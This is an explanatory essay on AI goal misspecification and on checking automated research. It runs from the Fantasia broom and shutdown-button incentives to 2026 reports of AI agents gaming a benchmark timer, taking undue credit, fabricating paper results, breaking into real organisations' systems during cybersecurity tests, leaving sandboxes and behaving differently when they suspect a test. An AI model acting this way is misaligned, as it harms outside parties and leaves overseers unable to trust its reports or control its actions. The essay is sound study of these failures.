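An agent that executes reliably, planning well and repairing its mistakes, can still spend months on the wrong thing. Soares devoted most of his 2017 talk to this problem. His main example was the broom in *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse enchants to fill a cauldron and then cannot stop.

### The cauldron

Suppose Mickey wrote a planning program for the broom, of the kind described earlier, which predicts the expected score of each possible action and picks one that scores high. Soares's slides *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, adapted from a talk by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, give the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The expected score of an action is then the probability that the cauldron will be full.

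The broom fetches water, as Mickey hoped, but keeps going after the cauldron is full. One reason is that the scoring function leaves out most of what Mickey cares about. The table shows the values from Soares's slides.

| Outcome | Broom's score | Mickey's score |
|---|---|---|
| The cauldron is full | 1 | 1 |
| The cauldron is empty | 0 | 0 |
| The workshop floods | Not counted | −10 |
| The result is funny | Not counted | +0.2 |
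| Someone dies | Not counted | −1,000,000 |

Mickey's real list would be much longer. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's general point that when an objective depends on only some of the variables a system controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values. In Mickey's case, the neglected variable is the amount of water on the floor.

The other reason is that the broom maximises its expected score. Extra buckets earn no extra points, but a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron scores higher than a 99.9% chance. The cauldron might have a slow leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. As long as the broom has time and buckets to spare, it can use them to make success a little more certain.

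Suppose the cauldron is 99.9% certain to be full, and one more bucket would raise that to 99.99% but carry a 1% chance of a flood. The broom's expected score rises by 0.0009, so it fetches the bucket. Mickey scores a flood as −10, so for him the bucket is worth 0.0009 − 0.01 × 10, or about −0.1, and he would stop. He could add a term for floods to the broom's score, but the broom would then search for other ways to raise the probability, and he would need to have anticipated their side effects too.

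Mickey had in mind a *task*, a goal limited in space, time and the effort it deserves. Soares points out that limiting the main goal is not enough, because a system may contain smaller programs that maximise something else, such as the efficiency of its memory. In 2017, researchers were still looking for formal versions of instructions as simple as "don't try too hard".

Research goals easily become open-ended, because another measurement can nearly always make a conclusion slightly more certain. Researchers who want to know whether a material conducts well enough will measure it a few times and move on, but an AI system that maximises the probability of being right could keep measuring until it was using every instrument in the building.

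### The suspend button

Mickey may not be able to switch the broom off if it goes wrong. A broom that can predict the effects of its actions will predict that it can't fill the cauldron while suspended, so preventing suspension raises its expected score.

The natural fix is to include the button in the scoring function. In Soares's slides, the broom scores 1 if the button is off and the cauldron is full, or if the button is on and the broom has suspended itself. Otherwise, it scores 0.

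This gives the broom an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. If it has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron but is almost certain it can suspend itself, it does better when someone presses the button, so it may try to provoke Mickey into pressing it. If Mickey cuts the score for suspension to 0.5, the broom does better when nobody presses the button, so it may try to keep him away. The broom could also start a second broom and then suspend itself, which satisfies the definition of suspension while the water keeps rising.

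Mickey could instead set the score for suspension equal to whatever the broom expects to get by carrying on. Call that amount *v*, and let *p* be the probability that someone presses the button. The expected score is then

(1 − *p*) · *v* + *p* · *v* = *v*.

The probability *p* has dropped out, so the broom gains nothing by influencing Mickey. But the broom also chooses as it would if nobody could press the button. According to Soares, such a system would approve a software update that deleted the button as unused code, or would build helpers that ignored it. He wanted a system that operators can always switch off, that has no incentive to control the switch, and that has an incentive to keep the switch working. Nobody had found a design that met all three conditions.

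### Four propositions

Soares bases his wider concern on four propositions.

- *Orthogonality*: an AI system could in theory pursue almost any objective, however capable it is. A very intelligent broom would not abandon cauldrons as beneath it unless someone had built it to.
- *Instrumental convergence*: most objectives lead to the same subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. A robot that Russell imagines fetching milk takes the safer road to the shop. It does not fear death, but it cannot deliver the milk if a lorry hits it.
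- *Capability gain*: AI systems could become much more capable, perhaps quickly. A large company might buy a promising start-up and give its software vastly more computing power.
- *Alignment difficulty*: at least one part of building an AI that does something large and good is a deep technical problem.

Together, these claims imply that powerful systems will not automatically share people's objectives, that systems with other objectives would tend to compete with people for resources and might win, and that preventing this is hard. Soares says this makes the problem important but not hopeless. He compares the engineering to building a space probe, which nobody can repair after launch if the part that receives repairs is broken.

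The second proposition depends on how hard a system optimises and how far ahead it plans. An agent with a year to cure a disease could gain a great deal by acquiring more computers, while one with an afternoon to tidy a dataset gains almost nothing. The argument is therefore strongest for the long, well-funded projects that would make automated researchers valuable.

### Why a wrong objective persists

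A system has an incentive to correct its false beliefs because they lower its score on its own objective, but it has no such incentive to correct a wrong objective. Soares writes *V* for what people intend and *U* for what the system ends up pursuing. If *U* matches *V* during training but differs from it afterwards, pursuing *U* does not lower the system's score on *U*, so people have to notice the difference and correct it.

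Evolution is his example of how *U* and *V* diverge. Natural selection "trained" human brains for a single result, the spread of genes. People came to value food, love and beauty because these helped their ancestors reproduce. They now enjoy many of these things even while using birth control to avoid reproducing.

In research, the difference between what people want and what they reward is unusually hard to notice. People want a true and useful answer, but they usually cannot recognise one immediately, so they reward something they can see, such as a benchmark score or a paper that convinces reviewers.

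Suppose a system finishes 100 projects, 20 of which produce true results. If reviewers accept 90% of the true results and 10% of the false ones, they accept 26 papers, of which 18 are true. Now suppose that training for acceptance teaches the system to write up false results so well that reviewers accept half of them. The number of accepted papers, which is the measure people reward, more than doubles to 58, but still only 18 are true.

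A system can exploit a measure without being clever or dishonest. In an experiment that Soares cites, Bird and Layzell used a simple search program to evolve a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The program turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up an oscillation from the testing equipment and played it back.

### Gaming a speed test

In 2026, researchers tested whether AI models could beat the speed record for training a neural network on one A100 GPU to classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 collection with 94% accuracy. The record for this standard exercise was 1.98 seconds. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each had five attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

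Fable 5 beat the record legitimately. It trained the network on shrunken images first and full-size images later, a technique researchers had already used for larger photographs but not in this contest. Its best program averaged 1.828 seconds over 200 runs, a 7.6% improvement.

However, the automatic timer had measured a 22.0% improvement for Fable 5. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because the timer used fewer runs, but much of the difference came from specification gaming. Fable 5 moved some of the work to before the timing started. It also resubmitted the same program repeatedly, for about 60 rounds in one attempt, to try to get a faster machine. And it left the GPU idle for 60 seconds before each timed run, because a cool chip runs slightly faster.

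Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the record, so the researchers started them from an older program. Their measured gains were 22.9% and 23.4%, mostly from cutting training time that the researchers had added as padding. Both models gamed the timer too, but less often and less ingeniously.

Fable 5's notes suggest that it understood the difference between a faster method and a better reading. It called its real improvements "genuine" but didn't use the word for the cooling or the search for fast machines. It did not treat these as cheating, though, and it openly described the search for fast machines in a final report. In that report, it also took credit for features that had been in the program from the start.

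In one attempt, Fable 5 had used about half of its tokens when it declared its work complete. The software then sent a standard message telling it to keep improving its score until the budget ran out, and the model turned to gaming the score by cooling the GPU. Other attempts followed the same sequence. The instruction to continue made the goal open-ended, as maximisation did for the broom. One exercise with five attempts per model cannot show how common this is, but models in Epoch AI's test of invention behaved similarly, rerunning nearly identical training to catch a lucky score.

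Gaming also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged that the model had in some cases cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had previously tested. The model's 50% time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, and more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure robust.

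### The cybersecurity incidents

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident and a longer assessment of the models' behaviour.

In each test, the model had to find a hidden piece of data in a simulated network. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the real internet, and nobody had told it which systems were off limits.

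- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it gained to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's, and damaged some of its data.
- An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated system, then stopped when it realised that the system was real. When Anthropic reran the episode from that point, the model usually carried on.
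- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to give up. A fault in the testing software kept the session going, and the model went on to break into someone else's system.

Anthropic at first thought that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation, but later decided that it had relied too much on their stated beliefs. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that were given the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. When researchers edited the record to make the surroundings look more real, Mythos 5 mentioned possible harm more often but mostly behaved as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

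Anthropic identified two faults: *biased reasoning*, which means reading evidence in whatever way allows the work to continue, and *recklessness*, which means pressing on with a task even when this could do harm. The models were trying to complete the exercise and gave too little weight to everything else, much as the broom did. They were not pursuing hidden aims, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal what they had done. A search of about 481 million other records found no further incidents as serious.

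A similar problem appeared in tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had deliberately connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

#### Where the fault came from

Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it suspects that some models overstep boundaries more than others mainly because of specification gaming during training. Its researchers had deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 to exploit flawed tasks. In a simplified simulation of another attack, this one by OpenAI's models, that version attacked an outside company in 38% of runs. Anthropic's eight ordinary models never did. Learning to exploit flawed tasks can therefore lead to more serious misbehaviour, at least when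 the training strongly encourages it.

Training can also reduce the problem. Anthropic gives models some tasks with a legitimate obstacle that makes them impossible, and rewards a model only if it accepts failure without trying to get round the obstacle. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early tasks of this kind and another without them. Anthropic released the second version because employees found it more usable and its safety scores were only slightly worse, but it now considers that decision a mistake.

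In a later experiment, Anthropic continued training from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's development, this time with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, the checkpoint averaged 5.2, the released model 4.1 and the retrained version 2.8. The choice of which version to release also relied on an incomplete measure, since employees could feel the difference in usefulness but the existing tests did not cover the situation that later caused harm.

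### Are newer models more reliable?

Several tests suggest that Anthropic's later models respect boundaries better, although the tests differ and their rates are not comparable with one another.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| A severely harmful act in a simulated version of the incidents | 82% | Opus 5: 31%; Mythos 5.1: 33% |
| An attempt to leave the sandbox during software and data work | 59% | Opus 5: 15%; Mythos 5.1: 0% |
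| Use of outside files or credentials in a deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% | Opus 5.5: 3.3%; Mythos 5.2: 3.1% |

A *sandbox* is a closed computing environment that a program is not supposed to leave. The figures in the first two rows come from Anthropic's September assessment, and those in the last row come from tests of Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes that model's release. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports the improvement and stresses that the tests were controlled.

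The fall from 39% to 3.1% is large, but an automated researcher would face many tempting situations. If a model commits a violation in 3.1% of them and a project contains 50, the chance of at least one violation is 1 − 0.969⁵⁰, or about 79%. This assumes that the situations are independent and as tempting as those in the test, which Anthropic designed to provoke violations.

Misbehaviour seems to be far less common in ordinary work. Anthropic reported in September that its monitoring had flagged misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and that each time the model had been trying to finish the user's task. At that rate, a company running a million completions a day could still see up to 100 cases a day.

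There is also no guarantee that each new model will be more reliable than the last. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra followed within two months. The case shows that safety tests can stop a release and that further development can make a model pursue its intended goal less reliably.

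### Teams of agents

An automated researcher may be a group of agents, and a group can behave worse than its members do alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) investigated why, using software and consulting tasks. Much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team checked less than an agent working alone, and they were more likely to ignore a problem they found or leave it to someone else.

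Adding agents can reduce safety if each one relies on the others to check for hazards. Suppose an agent working alone checks for a certain hazard 90% of the time, so the check is missed 10% of the time. If five agents share the work and each checks only 30% of the time because it expects the others to do so, the chance that nobody checks is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

Srinivasan and colleagues found that it helped to put one agent in charge of safety, or to have a coordinating agent publish a safety specification for the team. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help. Human organisations use similar remedies, and these cost little compared with retraining a model. But they only make responsibility clear. If all the agents are copies of a model that explains away inconvenient evidence, the agent in charge of safety may do the same.

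### Models trained on language

The most serious objection to the cauldron argument is that nobody builds AI like Mickey's broom. Developers first train a neural network to predict human writing, then to follow instructions and complete tasks. The resulting model contains no line of code that gives a full cauldron a score of 1. It has learned from millions of documents that people dislike floods, and a current model asked to fill a cauldron would almost certainly stop at the brim.

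Soares answered an early form of this objection by distinguishing a system's world model from its objective, arguing that a system can know what people want without aiming for it. He added that doing what people mean might be only a useful strategy during training, which a more capable system could drop when it found a better way to raise its score.

Evidence since then partly supports each side. Instructions do change what models do. Anthropic returned Opus 4.7 to the point where it had found the real company and varied what it saw. Without changes, the model engaged with the company's systems in about 69% of reruns. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%). A notice on one of the systems forbidding access reduced the rate to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

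But the same model knew enough to stop without being told. When the researchers asked whether it had permission to attack the company, it said yes in 75% of cases. When they then asked who had given that permission, it admitted every time that its actions were not permitted. In the speed test, Fable 5 knew which improvements were genuine but still pursued the others. These cases differ from simple misunderstandings, which also happen. METR saw Mythos 5 occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks.

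The claim that a system will pursue a bounded goal to absurd extremes fits current models worst of anything in the 2017 argument. The agents in the shadow evaluations quit with most of their budget left, Fable 5 was ready to stop halfway, and the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to give up. When models did go to extremes, often the goal was impossible or the software kept them from finishing. Developers can repair these faults, but a company that wants long research projects will also want models that don't give up easily.

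The suspend-button problem has also not appeared in its full form. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the incidents. But when its researchers tested how a safety filter would have affected Mythos 5, the model often responded to a blocked action by trying a similar one. It also showed instrumental convergence on a small scale when it looked for money and accounts during its attack. It needed them only to finish the exercise, a narrow task, and had no plan to keep them.

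Soares's asymmetry between beliefs and objectives has held up best, because models now train on huge numbers of tasks that a program scores automatically. Training removes false beliefs about how software works, because they lower the score, but it can reinforce unintended shortcuts, because they raise it. During Mythos 5's training, 2% to 3% of all attempts were flagged for biased reasoning. The most common kind, at 42% of flagged cases, was the model reasoning that the tests would not check whether it had followed a rule.

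Still, Anthropic found that biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on, and that the impossible tasks reduced it. The asymmetry implies only that a wrong objective does not correct itself. Developers can correct it if they find it, though with Mythos 5 they found it after the damage was done.

### When a model suspects a test

Good test results are strong evidence of goal reliability only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Models have become better at recognising tests, an ability called *evaluation awareness*. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) found that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment test.

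Anthropic's researchers look for evaluation awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its words. They use the internal activity to check whether the model's belief that it was being tested contributed to an important choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of the audits of Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic published little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers cannot tell how far to discount the results.

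The size of the possible error depends on how often the model is suspicious. Let *w* be the share of tests in which it suspects a test, and let *r* be the rate of violations that the tests measure. If the model behaves perfectly whenever it is suspicious, all the violations come from the remaining tests, so its rate when unsuspecting is

*r* / (1 − *w*).

With *r* at 3.1% and *w* at 43%, this gives 5.4%, which would still be a large improvement on Mythos 5. With *w* at 96%, it gives 78%. These are worst cases, and they combine numbers from tests that measured suspicion in different ways. But they show that a low violation rate means much less if the model nearly always suspects a test.

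A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in a real situation. In the simulated versions of the incidents, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 committed severe harms only after correctly stating that their surroundings were fake. A model may behave unusually well if it thinks examiners are judging its character, and unusually badly if it thinks it is playing a hacking game. Anthropic therefore does not know how much it can infer about real situations from its rates of 31% and 33%.

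Training models not to mention tests would be a risky solution, since they might still notice them without saying so. Anthropic says it wants Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, and to act as if the consequences may be real. In principle, researchers can measure progress towards this aim by presenting the same situation with stronger or weaker signs that it is a test and recording how much the model's choices change. Researchers did something similar with Mythos 5 and found that it continued its attack despite most of the evidence that its surroundings were real.

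## Checking what automated researchers produce

People can check a research system's results even when they can't be sure what its goals are. They rely on these checks to decide which results are safe to use. Developers also use the checks in training, by rewarding the system when its work passes. If a check lets false results through, people may build on them, and the next version of the system may learn to produce more of them.

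### Four kinds of check

| Check | Cost and speed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Seconds to hours of computing, once someone has written the proof in a formal language | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
| Running code | Minutes to days, mostly of computing | A test that doesn't measure what people care about |
| Experiment and replication | Days to years, with equipment, materials and sometimes patients | A wrong assumption that the original and the repeat share |
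| Peer review | Hours of an expert's time, usually spread over months | Subtle errors, and invented results if reviewers see only the paper |

Checking a formal proof takes very little time. de Moura (2026) reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that one program can check all of Mathlib, the main mathematics library for the Lean language, in about 100 seconds. Running code is also quick, but in the speed test on small photographs, Fable 5 got a better time by cooling the chip.

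Experiments are the most direct test of claims about the physical world, but they are slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. After eight years it had completed 50 experiments. Peer review is faster but misses a lot. In 2015, psychologists reported repeating 100 studies that had passed peer review, 97 of which had originally found a statistically significant effect. Only about a third of the repeats found one, though a failed repeat doesn't prove that the original was wrong.

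### When half of what passes is false

Suppose an automated researcher makes 1,000 claims, of which 100 are true. A check passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. It therefore passes 90 true claims and 90 false ones, so half of the claims that pass are false.

In general, if a check passes a share *s* of true claims and a share *f* of false ones, then

(true ÷ false, after the check) = (true ÷ false, before the check) × *s*/*f*.

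There is one true claim for every nine false ones at the start, and *s*/*f* is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so true and false claims end up equal in number. The table shows what happens if one thing changes.

| Change | True claims passed | False claims passed | Share of passed claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| The check passes every true claim | 100 | 90 | 53% |
| The check passes only 1% of false claims | 90 | 9 | 91% |
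| Half of the 1,000 claims are true | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| A second check, equally good and independent | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| A second check that repeats half of the first one's mistakes about false claims | 81 | 45 | 64% |
| Ten times as many claims, but still only 100 true | 90 | 990 | 8% |

Rejecting more false claims helps far more than accepting the last few true ones. A second check helps a lot if it makes different mistakes from the first, and it only has to cover the 180 claims that passed. A laboratory that could never run 1,000 experiments might manage 180, so even a mediocre first check is useful if it takes few resources.

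In the last row of the table, the system produces ten times as many claims but finds no more true ones, which makes the same check nearly useless. Training a system to get its claims accepted can make this worse by raising *f*, as in the earlier example of the 100 projects.

### How a proof checker works

A proof checker can bring *f* close to zero. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for people to check.

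For example, Lean can check a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. In Lean, a number is even if it equals some number added to itself. If *a* = *j* + *j* and *b* = *k* + *k*, the author has to supply a number that gives *a* + *b* when added to itself. That number is *j* + *k*, and the rest of the proof rearranges the sum, citing a rule for each move. A small program called the *kernel* confirms that each rule applies. The author can use other software or an AI model's guesses to find the steps, because the kernel checks the resulting proof in any case. Even if an AI system makes a million bad attempts at a proof, the kernel will reject them all.

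Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles a year to repair, partly with Richard Taylor's help. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean in 11 days. The Lean version has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave occasional high-level instructions, such as which theorem to finish soon.

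In October 2026, Axiom Math announced a still larger project, to formalize the classification of finite simple groups in Lean. The classification lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days, and the agents produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

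The project also tested decades of peer review. Most of the problems it found were minor, such as typographical errors, but 34 points needed a more noteworthy change, about one for every 440 pages. The most serious problem was in the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem is true but the proof was wrong, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues avoided the faulty argument by taking another route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Reviewers had missed errors, but the classification was correct.

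### What the proof checker leaves open

A kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives the example of a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but allows *a*, *b* and *c* to be any natural number. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it can't be proved.

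Fermat's theorem is easy to state, so people can check the statement by eye. Anthropic also used a comparator tool to confirm that its version matched the expert-checked one in Mathlib. The classification is much harder to state, because Lean first needs a definition of every group on the list. Xena puts the essential definitions at about 5,600 lines, many of them in a library that AI wrote. As of November, Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. He thought the proof's existence was by far the strongest evidence that they were right.

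That evidence is more useful for detecting some mistakes than others. If a definition accidentally excluded a real group, the list would be incomplete and the theorem would be false, so the agents could not have proved it. But the theorem could still be provable if a definition included extra groups, though it would be weaker than intended.

Sometimes the Lean code proves a different result from the paper's. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that the code for around 38 did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. However, the three papers retracted by then, because of a sign error, had no Lean code.

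The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 OpenAI agents found that the Navier–Stokes equations for the flow of fluids can "blow up", and that Lean checked the result. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Lean's check establishes the theorem, but if they are right, people who read the written proof are learning an argument that no computer has checked.

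Finally, the checker itself can have faults. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in its kernel. A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. According to de Moura's *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), his team released a fix for the Lean bug within an hour of the bug report.

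Lean now comes with several kernels, including one with a machine-checked proof of its own consistency. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. It recommends that a trusted person write the theorem statement in a separate file and that several kernels check the proof against it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a few lines of nonsense that earned Lean's check marks by exploiting a mismatch in how Lean handles text. A command that lists a proof's assumptions exposed the trick.

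Programmers can fix bugs like these permanently, but people have to check what every new statement means. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but think a rushed one would probably do lasting damage. A slightly wrong definition in a shared library could affect every theorem that uses it.

### An audit of 117 papers

Research outside mathematics has no equivalent of the kernel that checks formal proofs. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three AI agents write 117 computer science papers for about $9 each. The agents chose their own ideas within 13 areas, ran the experiments and wrote up the results. The researchers then compared every paper with the agent's code and output files.

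| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | Kimi Code (K2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers whose results or methods did not match the files | 5% | 31% | 77% |
| Papers with a fabricated reference | 8% | 36% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 41% | 26% | 82% |
| Average score from a reviewer that saw only the text | 4.93 | 5.45 | 4.24 |

The category of fabricated references also includes real papers with the wrong bibliographic details. Some of the mismatches were much worse. Kimi Code invented results and reported comparisons that it had never run. The researchers judged that none of the 117 papers met the standard of a leading conference. Newer models might do better, but Codex's average score did not improve when it repeated some of the projects on eight much faster chips.

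The reviewer in the last row is an AI program that scores papers from 0 to 10. It gave Claude Code's papers about the same average score as human submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and about half a point more than Codex's, although Claude Code was six times as likely to misreport its work. Training on those scores could therefore reward an agent for being less honest. When AI reviewers could also see the files, Claude Code's lead shrank to about a tenth of a point.

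### The validation bottleneck

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) argues that AI is making ideas abundant while tests remain slow and expensive. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. In 2024, before they published the answer, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, an AI system from Google. Within two days it returned five explanations and listed his team's first.

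Penadés could recognise the right answer because his team had already done the experiments. A laboratory that started with the same five explanations would have saved years of searching but would still have had to test them. Gary Peltz at Stanford University tested five existing drugs as treatments for liver scarring, two chosen by him and three by Co-Scientist. In human liver cells, his two did nothing, while two of Co-Scientist's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to show that the system generally chooses better than experts, and a drug that works in cells still has many more tests to pass.

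Google DeepMind makes four proposals to governments and research funders:

- Give all scientists access to AI agents, partly so that they can evaluate the agents independently.
- Make public data easy for agents to use, with safeguards for sensitive material such as genomes.
- Pay for more laboratory capacity, including automated laboratories that many institutions share.
- Let peer reviewers use agents, especially to find errors, and have authors document how they used AI.

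Google DeepMind develops the kind of agents that it wants governments to provide. Its first two proposals would also produce more ideas to test, which would worsen the shortage of testing capacity unless that capacity grew at least as fast. The third proposal addresses the shortage most directly. The US National Science Foundation has already committed $100 million to a network of automated laboratories. Even these laboratories have to wait for cells to grow, so better ranking of ideas may be as valuable as faster robots. Reliable confidence estimates would help with ranking. AlphaFold gives them for each part of a predicted protein shape, but nobody has yet achieved this for open-ended scientific reasoning.

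Mathematicians also face a bottleneck, even with Lean. Thang Luong of Google DeepMind expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces results faster than people can review them. A formal proof can settle whether a theorem is true without helping anyone understand it. Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's proof, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

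### Work that only judgement can assess

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. Some tasks come with a number to improve, such as the speed of a program. In ordinary science, people can test a claim with experiments or formal methods, even if the results need interpretation. In what he calls *conceptual research*, neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people can only judge an argument by thinking about it. This category includes much of philosophy and many predictions about machines far more capable than any that exist.

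Whether work counts as conceptual research in Carlsmith's sense depends on what tests are available, not on how much thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because astronomers could test its predictions.

Carlsmith is mainly concerned with research on making AI safe. He is fairly optimistic about automating the experimental part, because people have a good record of evaluating ordinary science. He worries more about the conceptual part, because people have a poorer record of settling conceptual questions by thought alone. He proposes having automated researchers run experiments on evaluation. For example, researchers could train a system on easy problems and test it on harder ones whose answers they can still check. If it does well, that is some evidence that it would also do well on problems they can't check.

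One objection is that this test might not distinguish a system that finds sound arguments from one that finds arguments people like. The two would behave alike wherever people can spot a bad argument, and might differ only on the most important problems.

Another objection is that ordinary science also depends on judgement. In an example from a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, two measurements of how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a chemical signal give about 1 and 10 milliseconds. Repeating the experiments would confirm both figures. The likely explanation is that one method measures something else, such as how fast the chemical leaves the gap between the cells. Carlsmith replies that an experiment could probably test this idea once somebody had proposed it. But people have no comparable way to check an AI reviewer's report that a paper has no missing idea.

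If Carlsmith is right about evaluation, automation will speed up some kinds of research much more than others. AI companies can use benchmark scores or revenue to measure whether a model has become more capable. Much of the research on whether a far more capable model would be safe has no such measure, so it could fall behind.

### AI reviewers

AI reviewers are cheap enough to read everything automated researchers produce, and systems such as the AI Scientist already include one. They can work well when they have something definite to check, such as a proof. Google DeepMind's Aletheia pairs a program that writes proofs in ordinary language with another that looks for flaws and returns the proofs for revision. Aletheia solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in a February 2026 contest, more than any other entrant.

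The text-only reviewer in the audit was much less reliable. Zhang and colleagues also gave it 200 human-written papers submitted to ICLR and judged from its comments whether it would accept each one. It accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR had accepted and 52% of those that ICLR had rejected. Its *s*/*f* is therefore only about 1.5, compared with 9 in the example of the 1,000 claims. Approval from this reviewer would raise the probability that ICLR accepted a paper from about 32%, the conference's overall acceptance rate, to about 41%. These figures make the reviewer look somewhat worse than it is, because ICLR's own decisions are partly luck.

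Adding reviewers helps little if they are copies of one another or of the model that wrote the paper, because they may share the same errors. In the audit, the three agents that wrote the papers also reviewed them with access to the files, and were still more generous than the human reviewers. For example, they gave papers credit for honestly reporting that an idea had failed, which the humans did not count as a strength.

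Even separately written checkers can fail together, as Lean and nanoda did. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) says he knows of no case where an independent proof checker caught an error the main one missed. De Moura views the Lean and nanoda failure more favourably, because the false proof had to exploit two unrelated bugs at once. A system that searches hard for a way past its checkers may find such a combination, but each additional checker with different faults makes this more difficult.

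Research groups can measure how often their reviewers miss the same errors. They can plant known errors in a set of papers, such as an invented reference or a result that contradicts the data, and count how many get past each reviewer and how many get past all of them. They can then choose reviewers that miss different errors, and give them the code and data as well as the text. This test works best for factual errors. In conceptual research, people can plant only the kinds of mistake they already know how to recognise.

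## Designs that would do research without pursuing goals of their own

Checks can catch bad results, but they do not change the system itself. Several researchers have proposed systems that would do research with no goals of their own, or with goals too limited to cause much harm. These proposals are attractive only if systems that are not agents can provide most of the benefits of automated research.

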